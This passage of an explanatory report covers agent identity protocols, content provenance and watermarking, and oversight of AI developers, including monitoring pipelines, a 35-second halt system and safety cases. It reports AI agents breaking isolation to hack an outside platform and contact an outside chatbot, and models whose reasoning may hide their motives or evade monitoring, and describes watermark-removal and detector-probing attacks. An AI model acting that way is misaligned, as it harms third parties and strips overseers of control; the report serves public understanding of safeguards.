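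An attacker may not need to steal the key. If a signature covers only the website's name, anyone who copies the signature can reuse it for any page on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, and suggest that agents also sign details such as the page they are requesting. Cloudflare recommends an expiry of about a minute, according to the technical blog post *web-bot-auth*.

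Agent operators and websites can adopt Web Bot Auth gradually, because websites can keep using their existing checks for unsigned requests. But an operator gains nothing from signing until some websites check signatures. Cloudflare helps by checking them for websites that use its network. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its requests.

Partial adoption gives websites less protection. A dishonest operator can leave its requests unsigned, or move to a new domain after websites block the old one. Meunier and Major say the protocol is for honest operators who want websites to recognise them. An unsigned request, like an unsigned email, does not show that the sender is hiding anything. If an operator publicly promised to sign every request, websites could reject unsigned ones sent in its name, much as browsers reject unencrypted connections to websites that use HSTS.

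Standardisation is running behind schedule. *web-bot-auth* gives 30 April 2026 as the working group's target for submitting its specifications for approval, but on 1 September the protocol was still a working-group draft.

### Agent cards and agent names

Web Bot Auth helps websites recognise the agents that contact them, and agent cards help agents find out what other agents offer. Google introduced agent cards in April 2025 as part of A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, and later transferred A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects.

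The hotel would publish a card at a standard address on its website. The card lists the agent's name, its skills, the address for requests and the login methods it accepts. Dana's assistant could read the card to learn that the agent takes bookings and requires an OAuth token, then obtain the token and send the request. Because the card comes over HTTPS, the assistant can check that it came from the hotel's domain. An operator can also sign the card, but the signature does not prove that the card describes the agent accurately.

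A2A needs no new naming system if the assistant already knows the hotel's domain. One hotel and one assistant can start using it without waiting for anyone else. A2A helps less if Dana wants any hotel in Lisbon, because the assistant needs a directory or search engine to find suitable agent cards.

Two proposals would put more of discovery into DNS. With DNS-AID, an organisation lists its agents in DNS records under its own domain, so another agent can look them up much as it would look up a website. ANS combines domain names and certificates with a registry of agents, and the domain registrar GoDaddy has built a version of it. Both let organisations reuse names they already own. DNSSEC could protect the records from forgery, but few domains have it fully set up.

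The designers of Web Bot Auth have proposed a separate kind of card in *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), an individual IETF draft. The card is a file that gives an automated visitor's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. A June version of the draft takes its basic fields from OAuth's existing list of client details, so developers have fewer new terms to support.

*Agent Identity Registry* (2026) is closer to a clean-slate design. Competing registrars would enrol agents. Those with secure hardware would receive the highest trust level, and others could join at a lower one. But an agent gains little from registering until websites check the registry, and websites have little reason to check it until many agents register. In the adoption model, s is close to zero for both. A large platform could solve this by enrolling all its agents at once, but this would give it much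 of the control that the registry is meant to avoid.

### NIST and agents from outside

NIST is working on agent identity but has not produced a standard for it. The project that Booth and colleagues outlined in February 2026 drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In mid-November, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page, still described it as a potential project and asked for comments. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the term the page uses for AI.)

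NIST (2026) completed guidelines on protecting login and access tokens in September, and in October it published a post on design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). In August, Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said the government had no unified way to establish agents' identities across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

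*Back to the Future* recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, linked to the user or system that operates it. The credentials should be short-lived and narrow in scope. They can also require the agent to prove that it holds a secret key, so that a stolen token is useless by itself. An employer can impose these measures on its own agents.

The hotel site has no such control over Dana's assistant. Booth and colleagues left external agents from untrusted sources out of the first stage of their project. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is studying how to link an agent's credentials to its user, but NIST describes that work as early. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, concludes that existing frameworks can handle simple uses of agents but that delegated authority remains a long-term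 problem for highly autonomous ones. NIST expects consumers to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

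## Provenance marks on AI-made content

Web Bot Auth uses signatures to show which company an agent's request came from. Signatures can also link a photo or video to the camera or program that produced it, so viewers can find out whether AI was involved. Watermarking instead hides a signal in the picture or sound itself. With either method, the mark must survive editing, uploading and sharing to be useful.

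### How Content Credentials work

Content Credentials are signed records that travel with a media file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, maintains the standard. Suppose a press photographer takes a picture of a flood:

1. Her camera records facts such as the time and the camera model. It also computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the image data changes.
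2. The camera signs the facts and the hash with a secret key. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, calls the signed bundle a manifest. A certificate links the key to the camera maker.
3. She brightens the picture in an editing program. The camera's hash no longer matches, so the program adds a second manifest with a list of the edits and a new hash, and keeps the first one as history.
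4. Her newspaper posts the picture on a social media platform, which shrinks and compresses it. This changes the data again. Unless the platform adds its own manifest, the record no longer fits the image, and most platforms discard it.
5. If a viewer receives a file with an intact record, software can recompute the hash, check the signatures and display the history.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lists screenshots and re-encoding, along with uploads, as ways the record can disappear. The Decoder found that the download button in Sora, OpenAI's video generator, kept the credentials, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without them.

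Like any signature, a valid record does not show that the content is true, since a camera will also sign a photo of a screen. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), an independent critique, adds that the hash skips parts of the file, called the exclusion range, so a checker cannot detect changes there. It argues that a provenance system should detect changes to any part of the file, and that C2PA's promoters have sometimes overstated what it does.

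### Watermarks and their detectors

SynthID, Google's watermark, uses two AI models that Google DeepMind trained together. One makes invisible changes to an image, and the other checks for the pattern they leave. The joint training helps the pattern survive filters, colour changes and JPEG compression. SynthID also marks audio, video and text.

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, 2025) describes the watermark's design and Google DeepMind's own tests of it. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the tests covered 30 kinds of alteration, and the detector for one version found 99.72% of watermarked images while wrongly flagging 0.1% of unmarked ones. At that false-positive rate, a platform that scanned a billion unmarked images would wrongly flag a million.

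Provenance marks are harder to protect from a determined attacker than from ordinary editing. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report, cites research in which attacks removed invisible watermarks almost perfectly with little loss of quality. Attackers can also add a mark to a genuine photo so that it appears to be AI-made. The report uses the term "reversal attacks" for attempts to make real content look synthetic or synthetic content look real.

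In October 2026 Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone, according to ケータイ Watch's *グーグル、AIコンテンツ識別ツール「SynthID Detector」一般提供* (2026). People can also check files in Gemini, Search and Chrome, as Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* explains. EBU Spotlight (2026), from the European Broadcasting Union, compared the main companies' detectors that summer:

| Company | What its detector reads | Known gaps |
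|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID, and Content Credentials in Gemini | Heavy edits; a photo of a screen |
| OpenAI | SynthID and Content Credentials | Video; images from before OpenAI adopted watermarks |
| Meta | Its own watermark, Content Seal | Some of Meta's own images after cropping |
| TikTok | Content Credentials and invisible watermarks | Files with missing or damaged marks |

Each detector recognizes only content made with its own company's tools. Someone with a suspicious image may have to try several, and even then negative results do not rule out AI. Content Credentials do not require a separate tool for each company, because any compatible program can read any company's record.

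Public detectors also help attackers, who can keep altering an image until the detector stops finding the mark. Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before a company opens its detector to the public.

The way a detector reports its results can also introduce errors. The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini about an image that the White House had posted. Gemini first detected signs of Google's AI in it, but in a third test reported that Google's AI had not made it. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, found that Gemini gave contradictory answers about one video in the same chat. The chatbot, rather than the watermark, may have been at fault in these cases. In October 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector had labelled five politicians' images as AI-made or AI-edited, although the people who posted them denied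 it. Google then updated the tool.

A detected watermark can still show that content is AI-made. In July 2026, fact-checkers at Snopes found a SynthID mark in a widely shared picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, which helped them expose it as a fake, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026).

### Combining the two methods

A signed record holds more detail, but a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. The watermark can contain an identification number linked to a copy of the record stored online, so software can recover the record if a platform has removed it. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review, concludes that the two methods are most useful when combined in this way. Young and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, but expect that the most capable attackers, such as governments, could defeat both.

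Text is harder to mark than images. According to Young and colleagues, signed records work only for text in formats such as PDF and Office documents, and anyone can weaken a text watermark by paraphrasing. Anthropic added a watermark to its models' text in 2026 because of new EU rules. Writing on Techdirt, Masnick (2026) objects that a label for any use of AI does not distinguish deception from legitimate help, such as help for people writing in a second language.

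### What companies deployed by late 2026

Leica released the first consumer camera with Content Credentials, the M11-P, in October 2023. Nikon and Canon have since added them to some models, and Google's Pixel 10 phone supports them too. In September, Apple (2026) announced its own system for the iPhone 18 Pro.

Google and OpenAI use both Content Credentials and SynthID. InfoQ (2026) reports that Nvidia, Kakao and ElevenLabs have also adopted SynthID. Anthropic has a public page, *Check if content is made with Claude*, where people can test image and video files.

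More software now displays the records. Google Messages on Android shows how a photo, video or audio clip was made if the file has credentials, but does not treat missing credentials as evidence either way (Sood, 2026, *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*). Meta has automatically labelled AI-made advertisements on Facebook and Instagram since June 2026, and TikTok has labelled more than three billion videos, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven platforms, one rule*. The number of labels does not show what share of AI-made content is labelled.

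### Tests of the platforms

In October 2025, Washington Post reporters made a video with Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that all eight removed the credentials, although the companies that ran several of them had helped to lead C2PA. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was altered or synthetic, and viewers had to click on the description to see this. The test used only one video.

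Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a larger test that month. It published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Google and Meta often failed to label content made with their own tools.

In March 2026, Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. These figures measure only labelling, while the Washington Post's test also measured whether the record survived. A platform can read a mark, show a label and still delete the record, so the next person who downloads the file has no record to check.

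Some of the failures came from mismatched formats. IPTC, a standards body for news media, explains that Meta AI marked its images with an ordinary metadata field, which Instagram sometimes read but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Even a shared standard did not guarantee that one company's software could read another's marks. Pinterest recognised OpenAI's Content Credentials but not Google's.

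### Failures of signing devices

Provenance records are only as reliable as the devices that sign them. In September 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6 III camera after a user found a way to make it sign an image it had not captured. In August 2026, *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) included an AI-made image that passed verification as an unedited photo from a Pixel phone, and a forged video that YouTube described as captured with a camera.

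The Pixel's camera app had the highest security rating that C2PA defines. Earlier in the year, Young and colleagues had warned that ordinary offline devices could not provide high-confidence records, and called for signing inside protected hardware. Newer versions of the standard let certificates include a device's security rating, so viewing software can treat weaker records with more caution. This helps only if the rating is right and the software displays it clearly.

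### What viewers can infer from a missing signature

Suppose half the images in a set are genuine and half are fake, and no fake has a valid credential. Let q be the share of genuine images whose signature reaches the viewer. The probability that an unsigned image is fake is then

0.5 ÷ [0.5 + 0.5(1 − q)] = 1 ÷ (2 − q)

With q = 5%, the probability is 51%, so the missing signature barely changes the viewer's estimate. It rises to 67% at q = 50% and 91% at q = 90%. DNSSEC has the same problem, since most honest domains are unsigned.

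In the formula, q includes only signatures that reach the viewer, so platforms matter as much as cameras. If photographers sign 90% of genuine images but platforms remove two-thirds of the signatures, q falls to 30% and the probability that an unsigned image is fake falls to 59%. If every platform removes the signatures, as in the Washington Post's test, an unsigned image is as likely to be genuine as fake, however many cameras sign.

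By contrast, a signed image is genuine whether 5% or 90% of other images are signed, as long as nobody can forge credentials. A photographer can therefore benefit from signing before anyone else does, if a picture editor, court or insurer checks the record. In the adoption model, s can exceed the cost for these users, though s may be close to zero for someone sharing holiday photos.

Forgery weakens that benefit, particularly while adoption is low. Suppose there are equal numbers of genuine and fake images, 5% of the genuine ones are signed, and 1% of the fakes have a forged credential. The probability that a signed image is genuine is then 5 ÷ (5 + 1), or 83%. At 90% adoption, the probability is about 99%. Early adopters therefore depend most on device makers revoking compromised keys quickly.

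When labels mark AI-made images rather than genuine ones, a missing label can be weak evidence that an image is genuine. If half of all images are genuine, and platforms label a third of the fakes and none of the genuine images, an unlabelled image has a 60% chance of being genuine. The chance may be lower where deliberate deception is likely, because people who want to deceive can choose a tool that adds no mark.

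### Disclosure laws

*AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Article 50 of the EU AI Act has bound companies that make or use AI since 2 August 2026. Providers must mark AI-made content in a machine-readable and detectable form, as far as technically feasible. Companies that use AI must disclose content that looks authentic but isn't. Indicator reports that all providers offering their products in the EU had until 2 December to make their content detectable. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

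A voluntary code of practice describes how providers can comply with Article 50. The 82 companies that signed its section on marking agreed to provide a detector.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day and applies to AI providers with at least a million users. They must put a hidden mark in AI-made images, video and audio, give users the option of adding a visible one, and provide a free public detector. Later stages of the law cover other parts of the chain:

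- **January 2027.** Large online platforms must detect standard provenance data, keep it where technically feasible, and show users whether it indicates AI or a camera. Sites that host AI models must not knowingly offer ones that leave out the required marks.
- **January 2028.** Makers of new cameras, phones and recorders for sale in California must give users the option of adding provenance data.

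The duty on platforms could do more for Content Credentials than another camera launch, because most records disappear on platforms. It also gives platforms a reason to adopt the standard, which they had lacked because they bear the cost while photographers and viewers get most of the benefit. But Young and colleagues warn that platforms may comply by displaying ordinary metadata, which anyone can edit. They also point out that no existing mark is permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as the law aims for marks to be.

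Early compliance was poor. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS checked thirteen AI providers and found no dedicated public detector at seven. Among the other six, only one provider's detector correctly identified all the test images made with that provider's own tool.

A hidden mark also does not inform the public unless someone displays it. By 11 October 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 US campaign videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70% did not disclose their use of AI, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). California's transparency act would not by itself have changed this, because it lets the person using the tool decide whether to add a visible label.

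### A clean-slate alternative

In a clean-slate design, every camera and phone would sign what its sensor captured. Every viewing program would check each image and warn users about any without a valid signature, so platforms could no longer remove the provenance record unnoticed.

Apple's Reference Image system comes closest to this on the camera side. *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) explains that each camera sensor generates its own secret key in the factory and never releases it. When the user turns on Reference mode, the sensor signs the raw data before any other part of the phone can process it, and a security chip signs details such as the zoom. If the user later wants a verified picture, Apple's servers check both signatures, turn the data into a viewable image and sign the result. The user can then edit the normal photo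 freely and keep the reference version for comparison.

Apple designs the phone, its software and the servers, so it could introduce all this without persuading other companies. It can also revoke a sensor whose pictures look physically implausible. But it does not control the platforms where people share photos, and at launch, viewing programs from other companies had been promised but were not yet available. Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether its fraud checks look for photos of screens.

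Extending this design to everyone would take years, because most existing phones cannot sign photos at the sensor. Suppose every new phone could do so from 2028 and people replaced their phones every four years. Three-quarters of phones would have the feature by 2031. If their owners used it for one photo in five, 15% of genuine photos would be signed, and an unsigned photo in the earlier example would have a 54% chance of being fake. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how most genuine photos could remain unsigned long after most phones can sign them, if signing is optional.

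Requiring signatures would speed up their adoption, but warnings about unsigned images would at first appear mostly on honest people's images. Developers of image viewers would probably have to wait until most images were signed before showing such warnings, as browser makers did with encryption.

### Privacy and exclusion

Signed records can expose the people who make them. Masnick describes a scenario from WITNESS in which a documentary filmmaker uses C2PA software because her distributors require it. She enters her name, email address and country when she installs it. She later records evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to send it to reporters anonymously, but the signed record might reveal who she is.

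Defenders of the standard can answer that it does not require a name. Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024) explains that the maker of the software or hardware issues the signature, and that adding a person's identity is optional. Apple puts the same signature on every Reference Image, so the signature does not identify the photographer. *The Birthmark Standard* (2026) proposes another way to protect privacy, using secure hardware and a shared blockchain.

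These answers show that provenance and anonymity are compatible, but they don't protect a user whose software adds her details to the record without making this clear. Removing the record before sharing the file would protect her source material but also remove the evidence that it was authentic. Software should therefore leave identity out by default and let users see what a record contains before they share it.

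The exclusion objection concerns people who cannot sign their images, such as those with older phones. If 90% of genuine images had signatures, the other 10% would be unsigned like the fakes, and a viewer who relied only on signatures would judge each of them 91% likely to be fake. A genuine video of police violence from a cheap phone could then be easier to dismiss than it is today, and this harm grows as a missing signature becomes stronger evidence that something is fake.

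Young and colleagues recommend research into displays and public education that would keep people from discrediting genuine media that lack provenance records. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* and Google Messages both treat the origin of such files as unresolved. This is accurate while few images are signed. If signing became widespread, viewers would have good statistical reason to suspect unsigned images, and neutral wording would probably not stop them. Fewer people would be affected if ordinary phones could sign images at low cost, but courts and newsrooms would still need to accept other evidence, such as witnesses and the original device.

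## Oversight of AI developers and their systems

Checking whether a company trains and tests its AI models safely takes evidence such as logs, incident reports and outside tests. Provenance marks, which can show where a video came from, don't provide this evidence. Someone must also be able to stop a model that misbehaves. Companies have mostly added these arrangements to their existing practices. Two clean-slate proposals would instead rely on mathematical proofs and on evidence from the chips that run AI.

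In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another communicated during a test and broke into an outside company's platform. OpenAI then tightened its safety rules. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the new rules, and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes them in detail.

OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages. During research, the model trains in sandboxes without internet access, because OpenAI does not yet trust training alone to make it behave as intended. During internal deployment, staff use it for real work, and it can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code. The last stage is release to customers. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to a new stage.

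### Logs and monitoring

Logs of a model's actions help only if someone reads them, and there are far too many for people to read. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains how the company automates most of this review. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to slower and more expensive AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning it has written out.

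OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams at once. If these teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, so a company with a fixed stock of chips could run those models only about 83% as much (1 ÷ 1.2).

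### Halting a model in 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop any job running a model on the company's research computers. The model's output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The delay occurs because the servers that run the model check whether each job still has permission to continue and save the answer for a short time. Since the servers perform this check, it works even if the researcher who wrote the job's program did not include a stop function.

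If Control Room fails, model output stops. By contrast, a browser that falls back to an unencrypted connection keeps working with less protection. OpenAI's design is safer, but a fault in Control Room could interrupt research across the company.

The 35 seconds do not include the time people take to decide. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training managed to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Under the rules it published in November, a job stops automatically if monitoring finds that a model in training has reached the internet.

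Control Room works because OpenAI runs all the computers involved, as the ARPANET's operator ran its switches. OpenAI cannot use it to stop a rival's model, and no developer could use such a system to stop copies of a model that people have downloaded and run on their own machines.

### Incident reports

Incident reports let other developers learn from a failure and let governments see patterns across companies. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that OpenAI was introducing an internal reporting process along with the disclosures. Any employee can now propose that OpenAI publish an incident, and an internal safety group resolves any disagreements. The company also searches for unreported incidents.

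AI developers must report some incidents to the authorities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI may learn of a possible incident through automated monitoring or from an employee, a customer or the press. Staff then assess its severity, investigate the cause and decide whether the law requires the company to report it.

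The company is therefore the first to judge its own conduct. On the web, browsers reject a certificate that its issuer has not submitted to public logs, so an issuer cannot quietly skip logging. There is no similar check for missing incident reports, so regulators may never learn of an incident unless an employee or an outsider exposes it.

### Outside testing and the voluntary pledges

OpenAI has outsiders test its most capable models before release. A voluntary agreement from late 2026 would make outside checks more common. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a White House accord with four commitments but no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports the deadlines that followed in December:

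- By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. It should also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. The companies also choose their own auditors, who may hesitate to criticise a client.

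The Paris Call, a November 2026 agreement, sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so it is hard to say what would count as breaking it.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach to severe risks and describes two kinds of safety case for misuse.

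One argument for a model's safety is that it is unable to cause the harm in question. Testers check this by giving it tasks that represent the dangerous skill and confirming that it fails them. Another argument, for models that have the skill, is that the safeguards are strong enough. Testers try to defeat the safeguards, with advantages such as full knowledge of how they work, to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might put in. These tests can measure how hard it is to get at a dangerous skill, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that more research is needed to relate that difficulty to the overall risk.

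In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for extending the idea to training by requiring companies to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from repeated trial and scoring. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because the new and complex behaviour that emerges as models improve makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

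Safety cases can nevertheless develop in steps. Twelve companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 international summit in Seoul, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that new laws increasingly build these frameworks into reporting requirements. OpenAI's governance framework already requires a written justification for accepting a model's risks, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification might no longer hold. A regulator could later ask for the same document with stronger evidence.

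### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a more demanding standard, a proof that an AI system's effects will stay within set limits. Their design has three components:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
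- A **verifier** checks a proof that the system meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right.

Suppose an AI system schedules a country's power stations. The world model would describe the physics of the grid and a range of possible weather and demand. The specification might limit the chance of overloading a line to one in a million per day. The AI would submit each schedule with a proof that it meets the specification, and an ordinary program would check the proof. If the check failed, a simpler controller would take over. Operators would not have to trust the AI, because the checker would reject a faulty proof.

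The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency supports this work through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme. The programme has funded mathematical tools for writing world models and checking proofs, and work on trial applications in areas such as energy. These are early steps towards the full design. The protections that OpenAI described in November do not include a proof of this kind.

The main objection is that nobody knows how to write an adequate world model for a system that deals with people or acts across the internet. The proof is only as good as that model. Let ε be the proven limit on the chance of harm if the world model is right, and δ the chance that it is wrong in a way that matters. Then

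chance of harm ≤ ε + δ

If ε is one in a million and δ is 1%, the guarantee is only that the chance of harm is at most about 1%. A better proof would barely lower that bound. seL4's proof likewise depends on its specification being right.

Supporters can reply that engineers should start where the physics is well understood, as on a power grid, and use cautious models that allow for many possibilities. AI can also do more of the mathematics. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents together to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This reply is convincing for narrow industrial systems. For a general assistant, the hard part is describing the world and deciding what counts as harm, and faster proofs would not solve either problem.

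### Chips that prove how they are used

The second clean-slate proposal would let inspectors check a developer's statements about its training runs. Yonadav Shavit set out a detailed version in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. Each AI chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model in its memory, in a form that inspectors can retrieve later.
2. The developer keeps enough information about each training run to show how it produced the model with that fingerprint. Inspectors can repeat parts of the run to check.
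3. Governments track chip sales, so that nobody can secretly collect enough unregistered chips for a large run.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every chip. If a hidden run used 1% of a company's chips, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. But sampling would miss any chips that are not in the register.

Some of the technical groundwork for overseeing AI developers exists. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can prove cryptographically which firmware they are running, and the company has developed optional software that helps customers confirm where their chips are. Proving what a training run did is much harder.

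Critics object that a chip's owner has physical access to it and may be able to tamper with it. The forged records from cameras and phones show that this danger is real. Developers also fear that inspectors could learn trade secrets. Supporters answer that seals and occasional inspections can expose tampering, and that digital fingerprints reveal little about a model. These measures would probably be a stronger deterrent to a company with a reputation to lose than to a government that controls access to its own data centres.

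Old chips may hinder adoption of the feature less than old phones hinder adoption of provenance. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip had the feature, chips without it would provide at most one-eighth of the total after three years. A few companies design most advanced AI chips, so a rule would have to cover only a few designers and factories. But without a reason to add the feature, those companies could delay for a long time, as chip makers have with CHERI.

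### The argument from time

The strongest case for incremental oversight is that the alternatives may not be ready in time. Shah and colleagues compare approaches that could offer "more robust, general theoretical guarantees" with ad hoc ones that would be ready sooner but less polished. They find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI systems by 2030, and doubt that the methods with stronger guarantees will be ready by then. They therefore want safety measures that companies can introduce at short notice, and focus on those that fit easily into current training practices.

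The slow spread of IPv6 and BGPsec supports their concern. OpenAI, by contrast, published its account of Control Room about four months after the July incident.

Oversight arrangements that work for today's models may fail on later ones. Much of OpenAI's monitoring relies on models that write out their reasoning, since a model that writes down a plan to cheat is easier to catch. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's motives accurately, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

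Oversight based on monitoring would be weakest for the models that most need it. The highest tier of loss-of-control risk in OpenAI's governance framework covers models so skilled that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out attempts to evade human control. The tiers for this risk are still partly exploratory.

Shah and colleagues accept that a model gets harder to supervise as its abilities exceed its supervisors' by more. They don't claim that their approach would work for arbitrarily capable systems, and they leave new risks from superintelligence to later work. They expect general abilities to improve without large jumps as developers add computing power and research effort, which would let tests reveal weaknesses before the consequences become severe. But they think AI could speed up AI research so much that people would have very little time to react. Gradual improvement from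 one model to the next would then give less warning, although AI systems could do some of the safety work.

The argument from short timelines is convincing about what companies should install now. It is a much weaker reason to postpone research on stronger guarantees, because work on a method that takes ten years to develop must start ten years before the method is needed. Short timelines also do not justify relying on inadequate safeguards. If neither monitoring nor proof can show in time that a model is safe, the remaining option is to delay the model.

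### Who pays and who benefits

A company can set up logs, monitoring and halts by itself, but it then pays for the computing and staff and bears the delays, while the public and its competitors share much of the benefit. In August 2026, OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Days earlier, according to The Next Web, Anthropic had published a risk report and argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

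The simple adoption model needs a change here. With a new protocol, a party that stays out misses the benefit that adopters share. With oversight, a company is safer when its rivals are careful, whether or not it is careful itself. Suppose there are six companies, oversight costs each one 10 units, and each careful company provides a benefit of 3 units to every company, including itself:

| What the companies do | Result for one company |
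|---|---|
| None adopts oversight | 0 |
| It adopts alone | 3 − 10 = −7 |
| All six adopt | 18 − 10 = 8 |
| The other five adopt and it stays out | 15 |

All six companies would do better if everyone adopted oversight, but each does better still by leaving it to the others. Staying out saves a company 7 units however many others have joined, so no number of adopters is enough to make joining the better choice. A penalty of more than 7 units for staying out would make it so. These figures are invented and leave out the public, which may have the most to gain.

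AI companies benefit from some safety measures even when their competitors don't adopt them. A halt system protects the company's own computers, and an internal safety review may prevent a lawsuit. Publishing incidents or delaying a model benefits the company less and may help a competitor. This may be why companies have gone furthest with the measures that protect their own systems.

The clean-slate designs differ in whether they benefit someone who adopts them alone. A power grid operator could benefit from a guaranteed safe scheduler even if nobody else used one. Chips that prove how developers use them are mainly meant to let rivals verify compliance with a shared agreement, so they are more like BGPsec, which doesn't benefit a lone adopter.

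OpenAI now argues for common rules. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* favours agreeing on safeguards today and strengthening them with experience, so that "perfect does not become the enemy of good". A later proposal would require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate each time their models reach an agreed threshold. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) says the company left the exact threshold open. OpenAI would benefit if its competitors had to bear costs that it already pays, but making every developer bear them is also how a common rule would remove the advantage of staying out.

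### What the US bills would change

Three bills before Congress in December 2026 would make some oversight compulsory. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ in who would do the testing and how far the rules would go:

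| Bill | Who would test models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or external use |

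A regulator's power to block a model's release would give companies a stronger reason to accept oversight than another pledge could. A developer that refused oversight might lose the income from the release, and its competitors would face the same rule. Browser makers have similar power over certificate authorities, because they can make an authority's certificates worthless by refusing to trust them.

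The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm to others. Under full liability, the developer's expected cost would be $10 million, so a safeguard that halved the risk would be worth $5 million to it. Without liability, that $5 million benefit would go entirely to other people.

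The draft also goes further than the other bills on timing. It would let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve or the resources that go into them, and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say these powers would in effect allow the government to ban fully automated AI research. Such limits address the worry that models may improve faster than the methods for checking them.

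Government testing also needs to be independent of political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House had asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI standards centre to report to it informally, although the centre is supposed to be independent. A company might win approval through political influence, or lose it for political reasons. Outside verification organisations would reduce this risk, but could become dependent on the companies they test.

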